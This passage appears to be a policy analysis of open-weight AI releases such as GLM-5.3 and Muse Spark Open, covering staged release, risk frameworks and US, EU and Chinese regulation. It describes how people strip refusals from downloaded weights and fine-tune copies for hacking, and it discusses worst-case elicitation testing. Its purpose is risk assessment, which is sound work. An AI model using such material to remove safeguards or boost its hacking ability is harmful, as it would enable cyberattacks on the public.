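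Investigators also have trouble finding out which model an attacker used, if any. The code that breaks into a computer looks much the same whether it came from GLM-5.3, a closed model or a person. The developer of a closed model can search its records for suspicious accounts, but when someone runs downloaded weights privately, only that person has the records. Investigators knew which models the hacker in Uren's example had used because they obtained the hacker's working files, which also contained a résumé with the hacker's full name. More careful criminals won't leave this kind of evidence.

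The lack of attacks publicly traced to GLM-5.3 is therefore only limited reassurance that criminals haven't used it. If investigators could identify the model in 2% of cases, and criminals had used GLM-5.3 in 100 separate attacks, there would still be a 13% chance that none had been traced to it (0.98^100). With 20 attacks, the chance would be 67%.

A disaster on the scale that Wiblin described would have been obvious even if no one could identify the model responsible. None had happened by the end of October, which is evidence against the most alarming predictions, at least over two months, but doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 had no effect or moderately increased crime. Isolating its effect has become even harder since Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November.

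## How developers and governments handle release

A developer can keep its weights private permanently, publish them on launch day, or choose something in between. It can run the model on its own service first, admit only customers it has checked, or publish the weights after a few weeks of testing. In practice, these options differ mainly in what the developer can still do when it discovers a problem.

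### What the developer can still change

A developer that hosts its own model keeps the most control, because it can change the safeguards or withdraw the model at any time. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens in June 2026, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Customers lost a model they were paying for, so this control also has drawbacks for users.

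Anthropic kept the same powers over Claude Mythos Preview. It also knew who every user was, because it admitted only organisations it had chosen. Vetting works much less well when approved users receive the weights. Meta gave approved users the weights for LLaMA in 2023, and they leaked within about a week.

| Option | Example | While only the developer has the weights | Once others have the weights |
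|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access only | Claude Fable 5 | It can change the safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model | Happens only after a theft or leak |
| Hosted access for vetted users | Claude Mythos Preview | The same, and it knows who the users are | Happens only after a theft or leak |
| Weights after a delay | GLM-5.3, Muse Spark 1.2 | The same as for hosted access, until the release date | It can publish corrections, which users may ignore |
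| Weights at once | DeepSeek-R1 | It can test and alter the model before launch | It can publish corrections, and it controls its own service |

A delay therefore gives the developer a period of full control, but what it gains depends on how it uses that time.

### GLM-5.3's two weeks

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks, explaining on its *GLM-5.3* page that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Security partners tested the model in controlled settings while Zhipu worked on its safeguards. According to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, Zhipu initially limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users. This limit became largely ineffective when Zhipu published the weights on 28 August, because anyone could then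 run the model privately.

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with a model. It used the same licence for GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model, but wrote a new one for GLM-5.3. The German site KIberblick, in *GLM-5.3*, describes the new licence as close to MIT with one added condition. A company that sells access to models and has more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a security review by Zhipu before using GLM-5.3 commercially. The condition affects the largest cloud companies but not criminals or the small services that sell altered models.

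The two-week delay was short compared with the lag between closed and open models. Because of it, an open-weight model with skill at browser exploits similar to Mythos Preview's came out 143 days after Mythos Preview was announced, instead of 129. Open-source maintainers also took about two weeks, on average, to fix a severe flaw that Anthropic had reported to them. If a partner had used GLM-5.3 to find such a flaw on the first day of the delay, the fix would have been ready at about the time the weights came out, leaving users no time to install it.

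Most of the defensive work that Zhipu publicised came before the delay. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported on *GLM-5.3* on launch day, and by then Zhipu and more than ten security teams had already found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. They had been searching since the release of GLM-5.2. (Yicai says that 1,097 of them were of medium or high severity, so the number of severe ones may be lower than Axios reported.)

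KIberblick says outsiders can't judge what the extra safety work achieved. The work didn't make the refusals hard to remove, since somebody posted an altered version online the day after the release. Stronger refusals would mainly have hindered people who used the unaltered model and asked openly for harmful things.

Two weeks was also too short to rebuild the model without the dangerous knowledge. Zhipu had made GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2's base model, and GLM-5.2's weights were already public. In principle, Zhipu could have repeated the later training without whatever had improved the model's hacking. KrASIA reports that this ability appeared as Zhipu trained the model on longer and more varied programming work, while Axios reports that Zhipu specifically trained it to find security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests an explanation consistent with both reports,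 which is that Zhipu rewarded the model for finding flaws and its skill at exploiting them then grew more than the company had intended. If that is right, Zhipu could probably have made a less dangerous model, but it would also have been less useful to defenders.

Testing can also give a developer a reason not to publish at all. Zhipu announced the approximate release date before the tests were finished and kept to it, which suggests it didn't expect to find such a reason.

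Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* welcomes the release and suggests such alarm may be excessive. It cites a joint US and UK test in which another open model, Kimi K3, failed to take full control in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. But that result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which later built working browser exploits in 12% of attempts when Anthropic tested it.

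KIberblick also plays down the danger, although it recognizes the real change, which is that no provider can block a person who runs GLM-5.3 privately. It correctly notes that someone who can afford the hardware could already have paid $20 for access to a hosted model.

### Muse Spark 1.2

Meta first offered Muse Spark 1.2 as a hosted model. It released the weights on 15 October 2026 under the name Muse Spark Open, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Between the two releases, Meta tested the model and gave the open version additional safety training.

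Meta says the model met the thresholds its own safety framework requires for release. It published a model card along with the weights and promised a full evaluation report "soon". Outsiders could therefore read the full report only after the release, too late for their objections to affect the decision. Even so, Meta disclosed more than it had the year before. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) criticised Meta for publishing its most advanced models without any public assessment against its framework.

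Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and running a model that large would once have needed a data centre. Meta says that it runs on two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512GB of memory each. KIberblick puts the price of one at a little over €10,000. For roughly €20,000, a small company or an individual can run the model without a hosting company that could monitor its use. They can also retrain it if they rent more computing power. On the day of the release, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced software support for fine-tuning the model.

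In the announcement, Meta reports "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" but doesn't say whether it also tested deliberately altered versions, which is an important omission for open weights.

### Testing the model that an attacker would make

A developer can find out in advance what an altered version could do by making one itself. The test has five parts:

1. The developer chooses a dangerous ability and decides what level of it would be unacceptable.
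2. It trains a private copy to comply with every request and to be as good as possible at the dangerous task.
3. It tests that copy with the tools an attacker would have, such as web search.
4. It compares the results with the unacceptable level and with what existing models can do.
5. It uses the comparison to decide whether to publish the original weights.

OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Eric Wallace and colleagues trained the model in biology using tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it use a web browser. They trained it in hacking using capture-the-flag exercises, where the solver has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

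The altered gpt-oss fell short of o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of danger in both subjects. Wallace and colleagues found that the altered model was slightly more capable in biology than other companies' open models but didn't advance the frontier much. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with o3 tested whether the altered model would be dangerous in absolute terms, while the comparison with open models tested how much risk it would add, since criminals could already have downloaded and altered those. A model could pass one test and fail the other. For example, if every open model were already very dangerous, a new one could add almost no risk and still be far above the "High" level.

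Such a test can underestimate the danger. It shows that at least one team could reach a certain level of capability, but a better team, or the same team with next year's methods, might reach a higher one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore claims too much when it says that the test gives a tighter upper bound on what people could extract from the weights.

### The November 2026 framework

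Zhipu (under the name Z.AI) and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published the framework in November 2026. They adapted an earlier set of guidelines, many of which assume that the developer can restrict access, watch for misuse and withdraw a model. Their main advice is to assess the range of versions people are likely to make from a model, not just the one the developer publishes.

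For a closed model, the developer can measure a dangerous ability in the system as customers will use it. For an open model, the framework's advice amounts to measuring

C(B) = max { C(v) : v can be made with resources B }

Here v is any modified version of the model, C(v) is its score on the dangerous ability, and B is the money, computing and skill available to whoever modifies it. The framework lists eight ways to modify a model or learn from it, including fine-tuning, compression, merging and distillation, and divides the people who might use the weights into four groups. The scores below are invented, and the ability becomes unacceptable at a score of 60.

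| Who has the weights | What they can do | Best score they can get |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run the published model and copy jailbreaks from the internet | 25 |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit the model on one machine | 45 |
| Professional teams | Retrain all the weights and build agents around the model | 58 |
| Well-resourced actors | Work with a developer's level of staff, data and computing | 66 |

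A developer that tested only the published model would see a score of 25 and conclude that it was safe. Even a test by a professional team would give 58, just below the limit. But if one well-resourced group made the version that scores 66 and posted it online, anyone could use it. The bottom row is therefore the relevant one, unless the developer has good reason to think no such group would share its work.

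The framework then sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even from uncensored or maliciously retrained versions, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for instance by hosting the model while it decides whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release.

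The framework's limits depend on a model's abilities, where people will use it, who might misuse it and how well society could cope, so the same model might be too dangerous to publish today and acceptable in a year. Because a developer can't add protections after publishing, the framework calls for a lower limit on dangerous abilities for open models than for closed ones.

It also tells developers to test again after any important change, such as new training data, new tools or a different kind of release. Under that rule, Meta couldn't have relied on tests of the hosted Muse Spark 1.2 when it decided to publish the weights.

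The framework is voluntary and sets no numerical limits specific to open models. The developer decides which zone its model belongs in, and a company that wants to publish has an incentive to choose green. The framework also leaves out the risk of people losing control of AI, because its contributors found no substantial evidence that open release increases that risk. This is debatable, since nobody can remotely switch off a misbehaving model on someone else's computer.

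Zhipu's involvement makes the framework harder to treat as independent evidence about GLM-5.3. The framework presents that release as a good example of staging. It also calls worst-case testing after hostile fine-tuning "a necessary step" before an open release, but neither the framework nor Zhipu's page for the model reports such a test of GLM-5.3. If Zhipu ran one, publishing the result would be a good way to show that the framework can affect a real decision.

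### The United States

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that advises the president on technology, studied whether the government should restrict open weights. It concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restrictions. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor open models and to act if they became more dangerous.

The advice suited the evidence at the time, when researchers had measured little marginal risk. But monitoring can't undo a release, and Özcan and colleagues warn that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. On the other hand, a government that restricted release after every alarming prediction would have blocked many useful models.

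President Biden's executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report to the government, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to publish open models, partly so that the world wouldn't come to depend on Chinese ones.

A year later the administration took a harder line on Chinese developers. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", as Uren reports. The Entity List restricts exports to the companies on it. Putting Moonshot on the list could make it harder for the company to buy chips, but wouldn't by itself stop anyone from downloading its existing models.

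Uren also cites a source close to the administration who told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Closed labs have a commercial interest in such a ban, but they may still be right about the danger. Uren opposes an outright ban on foreign models because American companies have good reasons to use them. The models are cheap, run on a company's own hardware, and have proved useful in security work.

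Toh and Jain want regulators to decide who may use each model by sorting models into three tiers. The public could download the weights only of models in the lower two. Regulators would rate each model on its ability, how independently it acts, the field it is used in, and its purpose and safety record, and the highest of the four ratings would set its tier. An education company therefore couldn't get a frontier model into the lowest tier just by calling it a teaching tool. But the proposal depends on other countries adopting it too. If only the United States did, Zhipu and Moonshot could still publish their weights in China, and Americans could find copies.

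The accord that AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so it can't legally prevent a developer from publishing weights. Meta released Muse Spark Open about two weeks after the signing. The strictest US action on model access in 2026 seems to have been the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both closed models. A government can enforce such an order on a closed model because one company controls access to it.

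### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models, those with "systemic risk", to evaluate them, test them against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and protect the models against intruders. These duties also apply to open models. The Act exempts openly licensed models from some paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, describes how developers can meet their duties.

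The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Engineers commonly estimate training operations as

6 × active parameters × training tokens

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters but uses only about 40 billion of them for each token, and those are its active parameters. A model like that would cross the threshold after about 42 trillion tokens:

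10²⁵ / (6 × 40 billion) ≈ 42 trillion

That is so much text that a very capable open model could fall below the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model based on its abilities, which would be the better test for one that is unusually good at hacking.

People who modify a model can take on a developer's duties too. According to the November framework, the EU applies this principle to changes that significantly affect a model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested judging this in practice by whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

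This test works reasonably well for a company that retrains a model extensively to give it new abilities, but badly for someone who removes a model's safeguards. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on removing GLM-5.3's refusals, while a third of the cost of pretraining even the much smaller gpt-oss-120b would be over a million dollars. Someone could therefore make a model far more dangerous while staying far below the limit. A regulator might argue that the change still affected systemic risk significantly, but would first have to identify the person responsible, who may have uploaded the model anonymously from another country.

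Özcan and colleagues call the Act one of the most comprehensive attempts to cover open models. They note that the Code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor a model after its weights are public, and so focuses on safeguards, documentation and warnings to users before release. The Code's effect depends on which developers follow it. The French company Mistral reportedly agreed to, but Özcan and colleagues were unsure how other developers of open models would respond. They also note that one company can freely publish, with little testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous.

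### China

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services cover both open and closed models. According to Özcan and colleagues, the rules deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with dangerous abilities.

TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, has written guidance specifically for open models. It recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks of a downloaded model and specify prohibited uses. The recommendations don't forbid anyone to publish weights. Prohibited uses are hard to enforce once people have a copy. Meta's licences banned military use, for example, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used its models anyway.

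Uren wrote in July 2026 that Beijing was reportedly considering export controls on Chinese AI technology, including open weights. Until then, publishing weights had suited both the government, which promotes AI as a global public good, and companies looking for customers abroad. Zixuan Li, Zhipu's director of product, told the newsletter *ChinaTalk* in 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models".

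Uren doubts that the Chinese government will stay comfortable for long with companies publishing powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove. Moonshot still released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so any new controls had not stopped frontier releases by then. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. If China did restrict releases, people elsewhere would keep the models they had already downloaded but could wait much longer for new ones.
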